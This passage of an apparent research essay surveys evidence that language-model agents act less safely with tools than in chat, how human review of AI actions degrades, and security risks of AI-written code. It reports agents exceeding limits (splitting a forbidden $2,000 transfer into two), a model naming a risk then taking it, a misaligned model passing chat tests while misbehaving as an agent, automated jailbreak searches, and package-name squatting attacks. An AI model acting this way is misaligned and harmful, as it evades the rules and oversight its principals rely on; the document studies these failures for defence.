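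Mistral-7B had the opposite problem. It called the tool for only 8% of the harmful requests, but 64.5% of its answers to the rest were harmful. In total, it gave harmful responses to about two thirds of the requests, yet a test that counted only calls would have rated it the safest of the seven.

### What the tools change

In the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, the wording of the prompts changed along with the tools. The chat prompts didn't mention tools, while the others often named one, so the models might have responded to the wording rather than to the chance to act.

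In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested models with and without tools, keeping the prompts and rules identical. The models handled bank transfers and were forbidden to send more than $1,000 per transfer or to split larger sums to get around that limit. When it could only reply in text, Llama 3.1 never broke the rules. With tools, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. For instance, it refused in chat to transfer $2,000, but with tools it sent $1,000 twice.

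According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but its results show that the other model, Mistral 7B, had violation rates of up to 18% in text and up to 76% with tools. The experiment covered only two older models and a single task, so it provides little evidence of how large the effect is elsewhere. It does show that different wording cannot fully explain the effect.

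Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, split the move from chat to action into steps. They gave eight open models requests from AgentHarm, an established set of harmful tasks for agents. They began with ordinary chat, then told the model it was an autonomous assistant with tools, then showed it the tools but asked for an answer in plain prose, and finally told it to use the tools. The table gives refusal rates for the two models with the largest overall drops and the two with the smallest.

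| Model | Chat | Told it is an agent | Shown the tools | Told to use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 85% | 78% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference. Showing it the tools accounted for 35% to 88% of the full drop in refusals across the eight models, even though the prompt still asked for prose. Part of this effect came from a line in the system prompt that favoured tool calls. When the researchers removed that line, showing the tools still accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop. The researchers used another model to judge refusals in chat but a program to count tool calls, so some of the gap could come from the scoring.

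The way a scaffold describes its tools matters too. Most scaffolds use a schema, a nested, machine-readable format that lists each function and the type of every input. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent. In three models, tool descriptions did more than any other part of the agent's prompt to blur the difference between the internal signals for harmful and harmless requests. Rewriting the same descriptions as plain text restored much of that difference, but keeping the schema and replacing its words with nonsense did not. The researchers suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate the schema with taking action.

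The server program would therefore avoid part of the problem. Its first question contains no schema, so a model that refuses the question in chat will also refuse it when the program sends it. The parser then finds no command and the loop ends. The risk is larger with standard tool-calling interfaces, which most developers use because they are more reliable than searching free text for a command.

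All of these studies concern models that can either refuse a request or act on it. They don't directly apply to a predictor such as Scientist AI, which would supply only a probability. The program using that probability would determine whether to act, so the predictor would have no refusal behavior to lose.

### Inside the models

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside their five models. As a model processes a prompt, it represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful chat prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. Earlier work had found that pushing a chat model's activations along this difference, known as the refusal direction, makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. A prompt's position along the refusal direction is a single number, called the refusal signal.

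In every model except Llama, the refusal signal was weaker when the prompt included tools. In all five models, the signal tended to be weaker for prompts that led to unsafe tool calls. When a prompt that led to an unsafe call was compared with one that didn't, the first had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it to its level in the matching chat prompt. If the weak signal were the only cause, all the unsafe calls should have disappeared, but in four of the models only 13% to 34% did. In Gemma 90% disappeared, but almost always because the model stopped making a call rather than making a safer one. Of the calls that the five models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Strengthening the signal further removed nearly all unsafe calls, but in Mistral and Llama it also removed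 about nine in ten harmless ones, and other models began to produce garbled text.

The signal therefore affects whether a model acts much more than which action it picks. It may not be a clean measure of refusal, because removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat, the opposite of what the earlier work would predict. A low reading could still serve as a warning that an unsafe call is likely.

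Rodríguez and colleagues found that giving a model tools mainly raises its threshold for refusing, rather than stopping it from noticing that a request is harmful. A detector built from a model's activations in chat could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present, though usually somewhat less well. But when the detector gave two requests the same reading, the model was less likely to refuse the one that came with tools, especially if the reading was low. The remaining refusals were also easier to break. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused in both settings and ran an automated search for small prompt changes that would break the refusal. For Llama-3.1-70B, the search succeeded on every request with tools and on none in chat.

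Pan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of a cause. They measured how the schema format shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations on harmful requests, then subtracted that shift as the model responded. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful calls fell from 95% to 45%. Subtracting more mostly produced unusable output.

These experiments need access to a model's weights, so they cover open models, most of them small. Gupta and colleagues and Rodríguez and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Reasoning might narrow the gap between answers and actions, but it doesn't reliably close it. Cartagena and Teixeira let their models reason, and Claude sometimes named a risk in its reasoning and then took it.

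### Questioning a model and deploying an agent

The studies discussed so far give a model the same request in two settings. Many safety tests are less like deployment, because they describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such tests cannot show how an agent built on the model will behave, because the agent differs from the model answering the questions in its inputs, outputs, interaction with the world and internal processing.

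Their example of the difference in inputs is a model deployed at an AI company that is about to replace it. A questionnaire states the facts in a few sentences, points out that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. A real agent in that position would receive a stream of emails, lunch plans, file listings and a fire safety policy. The news of the replacement would take up a line or two of one email, and nothing would mark the situation as a moral test. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, so a change this large could easily alter its behaviour.

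The outputs differ because a questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made options, while an agent builds its own course of action from tool calls or keystrokes. Each step can look harmless even if the whole sequence is not. An agent also acts over many steps, responding to results that no questionnaire could have listed, and its early mistakes make later ones more likely. Its internal processing differs because the scaffold prompts it to plan, breaks up the task and supplies memories of earlier work.

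Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. Much of what they cite on outputs and internal processing shows that scaffolds make models more capable. For example, access to tools raised accuracy on questions about dates from under 4% to 27%. Greater capability is a reason to worry about what an agent could do, but it doesn't show that the agent would tend to act differently, a distinction the paper itself makes. The matched comparisons of refusals are better evidence on tendencies, although they cover only obedience to harmful requests and not how an agent behaves when nobody has asked for harm.

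Safety training may also fail to carry over to long tasks with tools, because most of it rewards a model for the better of two short written replies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard training on human ratings. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat tests but was still misaligned in agentic tasks, so a developer who looked only at the chat results would have concluded that the training had worked.

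Cartagena and Teixeira suggest a possible explanation: writing text and choosing tool calls are partly separate processes, and safety training has mostly affected the first. But results from Nawal and colleagues suggest that the separation is incomplete and that training on text sometimes carries over to actions. They trained seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which included tool calls. Harmful calls then fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo, and these models still made at least 95% of the harmless calls. The other four gave no clear result. Two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one began repeating fragments of tool calls, and one stopped making about a fifth of its harmless calls. The researchers trained each model only once, so this is a pilot study.

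Training with tools would address the problem more directly, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt it would be enough. Anyone with access to a model can put it in a new scaffold, and good behaviour learned in one scaffold may not carry over to another.

### Newer models

Results for more recent models are less complete, and few compare chat with action. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, acting as agents, refused only 39% and 40% of the harmful requests in AgentHarm. Without matching chat results, we can't tell how much the tools contributed to these low rates.

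*RAIL Guard* (2026) compares the safety of models' text with the safety of their tool calls, and finds that a newer model can improve in one while getting worse in the other. GPT-5.3's text had a lower safety failure rate than GPT-5.2's (9.4% against 17.0%), but its rate of unsafe tool calls was twice as high (16.8% against 8.0%). The paper explains that OpenAI optimised GPT-5.3 for coding as an agent, which probably made it call tools of every kind more readily, but does not test this explanation directly.

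The same paper has the best evidence that a model's text can be a good guide to its actions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a safeguard that looked only at the text cut unsafe calls to 2.4%, compared with 6.8% for one that checked each call before it ran. Claude's written refusals tended to match its calls. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, checking the text hardly helped.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested models on 300 tasks that involved operating a computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both behaved unsafely on 79 of the tasks in all three attempts. In some cases the model recognised harmful content but didn't treat the next action as something to refuse. The paper concludes that the models' training covered writing harmful material but not contributing to harm in other ways.

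Models still differ greatly in how safely they act. *ActBench* (2026) ran several recent models in the same scaffold and scored how well they avoided 15 kinds of risky behaviour (higher is safer). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.716 and Grok 4.5 scored 0.130. Both scored 0.938 on the matched harmless tasks, so a company that tried them out on ordinary work would not have seen the difference.

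## What is lost when no person reads the answer

Some harmful answers get past any model's training, and in an answer-only system the next safeguard is the person who reads them. Human review works like a filter. Suppose a model gives n answers a day, a share h of them would do harm if somebody carried them out, and the reader catches a share c of those. Then

expected harmful actions a day = n × h × (1 − c)

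Suppose the model in the server example gives the company 1,000 answers a day. One answer in 1,000 would do harm if carried out (h = 0.001), and the engineers catch 90% of those (c = 0.9). That leaves 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.1 harmful actions a day, or one every ten days. The company then replaces `display` with `execute`. Nobody reads the answers, so c drops to 0. Because answers no longer wait for an engineer, the program now handles 10,000 a day, which leads to 10 harmful actions a day, a hundred times as many as before.

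These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to separate two effects of automation.

| | Answers a day | Share of harmful answers caught | Harmful actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers read every answer | 1,000 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Engineers read every answer, ten times the volume | 10,000 | 90% | 1 |
| Nobody reads, same volume | 1,000 | 0% | 1 |
| Nobody reads, ten times the volume | 10,000 | 0% | 10 |

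The higher volume multiplies the total risk by ten, but the company also gets ten times as much work done. The total risk would rise just as much if the company hired ten times as many engineers and kept reading every answer. The loss of review multiplies the total risk by ten again, because it raises the risk of each answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

### What a reader adds besides catching errors

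A reader also slows the system down. An engineer who spends 30 seconds on each answer can approve at most 120 an hour. If a faulty update makes the model propose the same bad command for every server, somebody may notice trouble on the first few servers and keep the command from running on the rest. An automated program may have run it on all of them by then. The formula leaves out this benefit because it treats each harmful answer as a separate accident.

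Readers know things that never reach the model's prompt. The engineer may have heard over lunch that an auditor wants the old log files, or that a colleague is installing a larger disk that afternoon. Some evidence comes from Claude Code, a scaffold in which the model Claude writes and runs software on a user's computer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes both, reports that users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or to correct it. This accounted for 32% of 500,000 interruptions, as classified by Claude itself. In a later survey, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude users which of their tasks AI would never be able to do. The most common explanations were that AI lacks the judgment and awareness of context that their work requires.

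Review also makes somebody responsible. Colleagues can ask the person who approved a command why they did so, and a reader who expects that question has a reason to look carefully. But this only helps if the reader has the means to judge the command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to double-check the output, but the products offer almost nothing to help them do it. Such users take the blame for failures without preventing many of them.

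A person reading the answer can also decide to do nothing. An engineer, for example, may see that the disk will last until morning and wait. A program that always runs the command with the highest predicted chance of success will run one even when every candidate is bad. A programmer can let the scaffold do nothing, for instance by setting a minimum predicted chance of success, but has to think of this in advance.

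### How well people review

The 90% catch rate in the example is generous, because people tend to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, recalls Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the better automation becomes, the less practice its operators get for the moments that matter. Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents, arguing in a position paper that long use of automation wears down the skills that oversight needs. The paper draws on research in other fields and on users' reports that they find it hard to stay engaged. In Anthropic's survey, people who delegated the most to Claude said they were learning as much as everyone else, but people can lose skills without noticing.

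The most direct measurement comes from an experiment Anthropic ran before changing how Claude Code asks for permission. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. In the new "auto mode", a classifier checks each action instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

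Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over a session.

If c is 0.136, the company in the server example would have 0.86 harmful actions a day with its engineers reading every answer, instead of 0.1. If c is 0.05, it would have 0.95, only slightly fewer than the 1 a day it would have if nobody read the answers.

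Real engineers may do better than the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own to lose and little of the background knowledge that makes a reader useful. They may also do worse, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes are subtle. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product.

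Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. The approval rate alone can't show this, because if one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who objects only to harm would approve 99.9%. Comparing these prompts with plans gives better evidence, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas a single command arrives in the middle of other work, among dozens or hundreds like it. They may reject plans because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger, but the rejections show that they are reading the plans.

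Many users choose not to be asked before Claude acts. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let Claude run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this sort of behaviour to "approval fatigue". Users who wanted fewer prompts could instead confine Claude to a sandbox, an isolated space where it can do little damage, but a sandbox takes work to set up for each new capability, while switching off the prompts takes a single setting.

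People also review fewer individual actions as they gain experience. In the autonomy study, new users let Claude run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. They can still stop a plan partway through, but they no longer review each action beforehand, and interrupting Claude doesn't restore a file it has already deleted.

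### When a reader approves nearly everything

Because readers catch so little, removing them may add little harm by itself. At a catch rate of 13.6%, removing the engineers while keeping 1,000 answers a day raises harmful actions from 0.86 to 1 a day, an increase of 16%. If the company also moves to 10,000 answers a day, the total rises to 10, but almost all of that increase comes from the higher volume.

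The tester experiment also suggests that a person adds little to a good automatic check. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the classifier had let through. Together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Defenders of review can reply that its rare refusals may be the ones that matter. The formula counts every harmful action equally, but one command may waste an hour and another may destroy the company's records. Suppose that one harmful command in 100 does 1,000 times as much damage as each of the others, and that a reader catches 90% of these disasters but only 14% of the rest. For every 100 harmful commands, the damage is

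with the reader: 99 × 0.86 × 1 + 1 × 0.10 × 1,000 ≈ 185

without the reader: 99 × 1 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,099

This reader catches only about 15% of harmful commands, yet removing them makes the damage six times as large.

The arithmetic is sound, but there is little evidence that people reading individual commands spot disasters that reliably. The testers missed most of the planted commands even though the danger was clear. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved each action by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because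 people who choose different modes may be doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

The reply is more convincing for decisions that people actually examine, as they seem to do with plans. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes Claude makes to live systems, which fits with reserving human review for selected actions.

Even an inattentive reader can catch a repeated mistake. An engineer who has a 13.6% chance of noticing a bad command each time has about a 95% chance of catching it at least once in 20 viewings, and the company can then fix the cause. A classifier that wrongly allows a command is likely to allow it again under the same conditions. But the 95% figure assumes that each viewing is independent, and an engineer who has already approved a command ten times will probably approve it again.

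### Why companies remove the reader

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern argued that competition would push people out of the loop even if everyone knew the risks. The first part of the argument is about speed and uses Amdahl's law, from computer design. As engineers speed up some steps of a process, the other steps take up a growing share of the total time.

In the server example, suppose the model needs 3 seconds to answer and the engineer needs 30 seconds to read. Making the model instantaneous would cut the total from 33 seconds to 30, which is only 10% faster. Removing the engineer would cut it to 3 seconds, which is eleven times as fast. As models get faster, the engineer accounts for a larger share of the delay. Reading also limits volume, because 1,000 answers at 30 seconds each take one engineer more than eight hours, a full working day. To read 10,000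 a day, the company would need about ten engineers. The two effects in the formula are therefore linked in practice, since giving up review is the cheapest way to increase volume.

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human supervisor accounts for half of the delay in each decision, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast, which is a crippling disadvantage against rivals without a supervisor. Gwern was not surprised by the debacle at the trading firm Knight Capital, because no profitable firm of this kind can keep many people involved in its trading decisions. When something goes wrong, its staff may struggle to find the problem before the losses grow.

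Recent figures from Anthropic's offices show how scarce readers' time can become. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for human input caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions. That figure somewhat overstates the problem because, as Neely notes, it counts a person going home for the night as a bottleneck. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) adds that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

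Some evidence suggests that developers get more done when an AI acts without asking for their approval. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode at companies that adopted it completed about 25% more pull requests (packages of proposed code changes), though these users may have been more productive to begin with.

Gwern also argues that people can make results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the human at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the human mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. However, chess is a favourable case for removing the human, because the rules define winning exactly, the board contains everything the program needs to know about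 the position, and no one makes new demands partway through a game.

In the second part of the argument, about capability, Gwern reasons that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose to only answer. With enough experience to learn when acting helps, the best agent should therefore perform at least as well as the best tool. It should often do better, because choosing actions also helps a system think and learn. A system can decide which parts of its input to attend to, how long to compute, which data to study and which experiment to run next.

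A model can make many of those choices, such as spending longer on a hard question or searching a fixed set of documents, and a person can still read the final answer before anything happens. Review gets in the way when the model has to act on the outside world to learn, as when it tries a command on a live server. If an engineer has to approve each attempt, both the learning and the work slow down. Gwern's case for agents is strong as a prediction about competition, but the argument that agents are more capable is a clearer reason to give models more room to compute and investigate than to let them carry out every conclusion unread.

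### A defence of answer-only research

Steve Byrnes argues in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* that research on oracles is not pointless even though agents can do more. He assumes that researchers can build a capable oracle that gives honest, non-manipulative answers, and asks whether society could then hold back from building agents.

Byrnes suggests that people can ask the oracle how to build a stronger one if it is too weak, and make the changes themselves. They could also ask it how to design a safe agent. More importantly, every safe design, including a cautious agent, will face competition from a more powerful and less safe one. Society will eventually have to agree on a stopping point, so it might as well stop at oracles, which could already supply much of the benefit of advanced AI.

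Byrnes argues that an agreement to build only oracles would be easier to keep. A rogue employee could make a cautious agent dangerous by removing its restraints, whereas an oracle would need more work. It would also be far easier for inspectors to check that advanced AI only puts pixels on a screen than to judge whether an agent's effects were small enough. As another reason for the restriction, Byrnes reluctantly suggests that plans for the distant future may not matter much, because AI could soon make all current thinking about the problem obsolete.

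The argument about the employee looks weak for today's language models, since replacing `display` with `execute` takes one line. Byrnes did say that the barrier was probably not very high and would depend on how developers built the oracle and controlled access to it. The rule about pixels doesn't ensure human review either, because a program can also read a screen. The rule would have to require a person to read the output and decide what to do, and checking whether someone is paying attention is much harder than inspecting a cable. A commenter under the post also noted that people who are formally kept in the loop may make little difference in practice.

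Gwern and Byrnes disagree less than their titles suggest. Gwern predicts what companies will do if nothing stops them, while Byrnes asks which limit would be easiest to enforce if governments or companies agreed to have one. Anthropic's change to Claude Code fits Gwern's prediction but doesn't test Byrnes's proposal. In 2022 Byrnes added a note that his post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking, so it is best read as a set of arguments rather than his current position.

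### How much use is automated

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little or no further input, and as augmented if the user works through the task with Claude or asks to learn something. In the September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its API, the interface that programs use to call a model, as automated, compared with about 50% of use on its chat product, Claude.ai.

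The share has not risen steadily since then. Automated use of Claude.ai had fallen to 45% by November 2025, still above the 41% of January 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). By February 2026, automation had also fallen sharply in API traffic (Anthropic, 2026, March edition). The types of work in that traffic had changed because Claude Code, which splits each job into many small calls, now made up a large part of it. API use was still far more likely than chat to consist of direct instructions that need less human involvement. In three months, workflows for sales and outreach had at least doubled their share, as had those for trading and monitoring markets.

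How much a person takes part varies with the product as well as the task. In the June 2026 edition, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

None of these figures measures how many answers go unread. Someone who asks for a translation and checks every line still counts as an automated user. The autonomy study comes closer, because it looked at individual tool calls, about a million of them, made through the API in late 2025 and early 2026. In 73% of them, a person appeared to be in the loop in some way, which leaves roughly a quarter with no visible human involvement. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on highly complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. Claude judged this from the calls alone, so the figures don't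 show whether anyone reviewed the results later.

Only 0.8% of the sampled calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

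## Answers that are computer code

A tool call such as "send payment" runs a function that a programmer has already written, so the programmer can work out beforehand what the call might do. When a model answers with code, it writes the function itself. The code is only text until something runs it, and then it can do whatever its permissions allow. Under an administrator's account, that includes deleting every file on the machine or sending copies to a stranger.

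No general procedure can work out from the text of a program everything it will do. Suppose somebody had written a checker that takes the text of any program and always reports correctly whether running it would delete a file. Anyone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text:

```
if checker(my_own_text) == "deletes nothing":
    delete_a_file()
else:
    stop()
```

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will delete a file. A program could run the checker on its own code and do the opposite of what the checker reports, deleting a file if it reports no deletion and stopping without deleting anything if it reports one. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no general procedure can decide whether a program will ever finish. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every question about what programs compute, except trivial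 ones with the same answer for all programs.

The theorem still allows useful checkers. A checker may be right about most of the programs people write, or it may reject any program it can't show to be safe, including many harmless ones. In practice, the bigger obstacle is often that a program's text doesn't describe the machine it will run on. A command that deletes old files from a folder called "logs" may also delete a company's orders if the folder contains a link to them, and the command's text doesn't show whether it does. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, note that static analysis, which examines code without running it, misses context and behaviour that appears only at run time.

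Code also removes most of the remaining protection from keeping answers narrow. A command of about 20 characters can install a package, a bundle of code published by other programmers. That command can fetch and run thousands of lines that neither the model nor the company wrote, and the publisher can release a different version at any time. A short list of permitted commands gives little protection if it includes "run a Python program".

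### From generation to deployment

In a typical software pipeline, a model writes code, automated tests run it, an installer fetches the packages it needs, and a deployment program copies it to the live servers. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a flaw in a model's answer can get through all of these steps.

Researchers gave the model Kimi-K3 a Java project that was missing the file for importing and exporting data archives. A specification described what the file should do but didn't mention security. Kimi-K3 read eleven other files, wrote a 207-line replacement and compiled the project. It also wrote its own test, which it expanded after finding and fixing a problem with damaged archives. The replacement passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the code worked, but failed all four hidden security tests. The code read uploaded files with a package's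 default settings, which let a file determine what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the package's safe setting and passed every test.

If a company had deployed Kimi-K3's version, nothing would have looked wrong until somebody uploaded a hostile file. The tests for correct behaviour contained no such file. The package was genuine, so it would have installed successfully, and the pipeline would have had permission to update the server.

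| Stage | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Nothing outside the model | Any mistake |
| Compilation | Whether the parts of the program fit together | What the program does |
| Automated tests | Results for inputs that somebody chose | Other inputs, and requirements nobody wrote down |
| Static analysis | Known dangerous patterns in the text | Behaviour that depends on the machine or the data |
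| Package installation | Whether a package with that name exists | Who published it and what it contains |
| Deployment | Whether the pipeline has permission | Whether the change is a good idea |

Wu and colleagues took many of their tasks from an existing collection, whose security tests often checked only a program's text. A program could sometimes pass just by including certain comments, which have no effect when it runs. Five security experts therefore rewrote the tests so that each attacks the running program.

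### Invented packages

Models sometimes write code that needs a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation just fails. But almost anyone can publish on the main public registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, so an attacker can publish malware under a name that models tend to invent. A pipeline that installs whatever package the model names will then run the malware.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript for *We Have a Package for You!*, the first large study of models inventing package names. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. Looking up each name in the package registry isn't a sufficient defence, because an attacker may already have published a package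 under that name.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named did not exist. The best model in 2024 had scored 3.59%, so the best result had not improved in two years. However, DeepSeek V3.2, the only model with downloadable weights, was now in the same range as the others, at 4.8%. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

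Counting errors can inflate these rates. Python code often refers to a package by a different name from the one an installer needs, and Churilov's earlier versions had counted some of these correct references as inventions. Correcting these and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found that earlier methods had also counted modules built into Python as invented packages, overstating the rate by up to 9.4 percentage points.

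An invented name does harm only if somebody has published malware under it. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. At least one carried malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them. A list of the 104 shared names was accidentally public during those six months. Churilov detected no effect on registrations, but the study was too small to detect any but a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

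Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the answers in Churilov's study contained an invented name. At that rate, a pipeline producing 10,000 such answers a day would produce 220 to 340 with an invented name, and nearly all of those would end in an error message. The danger is the few names that models invent often and that an attacker has already taken.

The five models answered from memory, and agents that can look packages up may do better. But when Djire and colleagues tested eight small models that run on a user's own computer, giving them information from the registry lowered the rate of wrong names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and language. Prompts that mentioned made-up packages raised the rate by up to 45 points. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the wrong names from small local models already existed on PyPI as lookalikes or low-quality packages, so an installer would have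 accepted them.

### Working code with security flaws

Kimi-K3's import file came from one of 450 tasks in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. They made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities, which required a model to write a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. Six models worked on the tasks without human involvement. Their code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of cases, but even the best model, Claude Fable 5, produced working, secure code in only 25.1%.

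The researchers then ran four of the models again, with one added sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder had little effect on whether the code worked, so part of the problem is that nobody had asked for security. But even with the reminder, most of the code was insecure or broken. Without it, the six models together produced working, secure code in 34% of the tasks that involved memory errors, compared with under 1% of those in which a program could expose private information. Careful programmers check memory limits by habit, but which data to withhold depends on a policy that the specification didn't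 state. An engineer who knows the company may be able to supply that policy when reviewing the code.

These figures don't measure how often ordinary code fails, because the researchers built every task around a known vulnerability and favoured difficult ones. For a more typical sample, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools in public projects on GitHub. The analysis found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python.

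Other benchmarks also show a large gap between working code and secure code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the attacks in BaxBench succeeded against about half of the server programs that worked correctly. SecureVibeBench has 105 tasks in C and C++, based on flaws from real projects. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best combination of model and agent solved only 23.8% of them both correctly and securely.

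The benchmarks show that passing the usual tests is a poor reason to deploy code that nobody has read, but none of this evidence shows that models write less secure code than people do. Egli and Balebako found that studies comparing the two contradict each other, often because the people and the models worked under different conditions.

A flaw in code that nobody reads can also make later answers less secure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave agents identical tasks in projects where similar code was either secure or insecure. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower when the existing code was insecure. Warning the agents about the existing code reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

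### Text that another program treats as code

A developer who never asks a model for code may still run some. Whether a piece of text is code depends on the program that receives it. Suppose an online shop has a model summarise customer reviews and puts the summaries on its website. If a summary contains a script, a customer's browser may run it. Similar problems arise when a program inserts a model's text into a database query, a file path or an email template.

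*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, published by the software security community OWASP, defines the problem as passing a model's output to other systems without sufficient checks. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so a program that acts on the output without checking it gives those people indirect access to whatever the program can do. In one of OWASP's examples, a chat feature turns users' requests into database queries. A user asks it to delete every table, and the program runs the resulting query unchecked.

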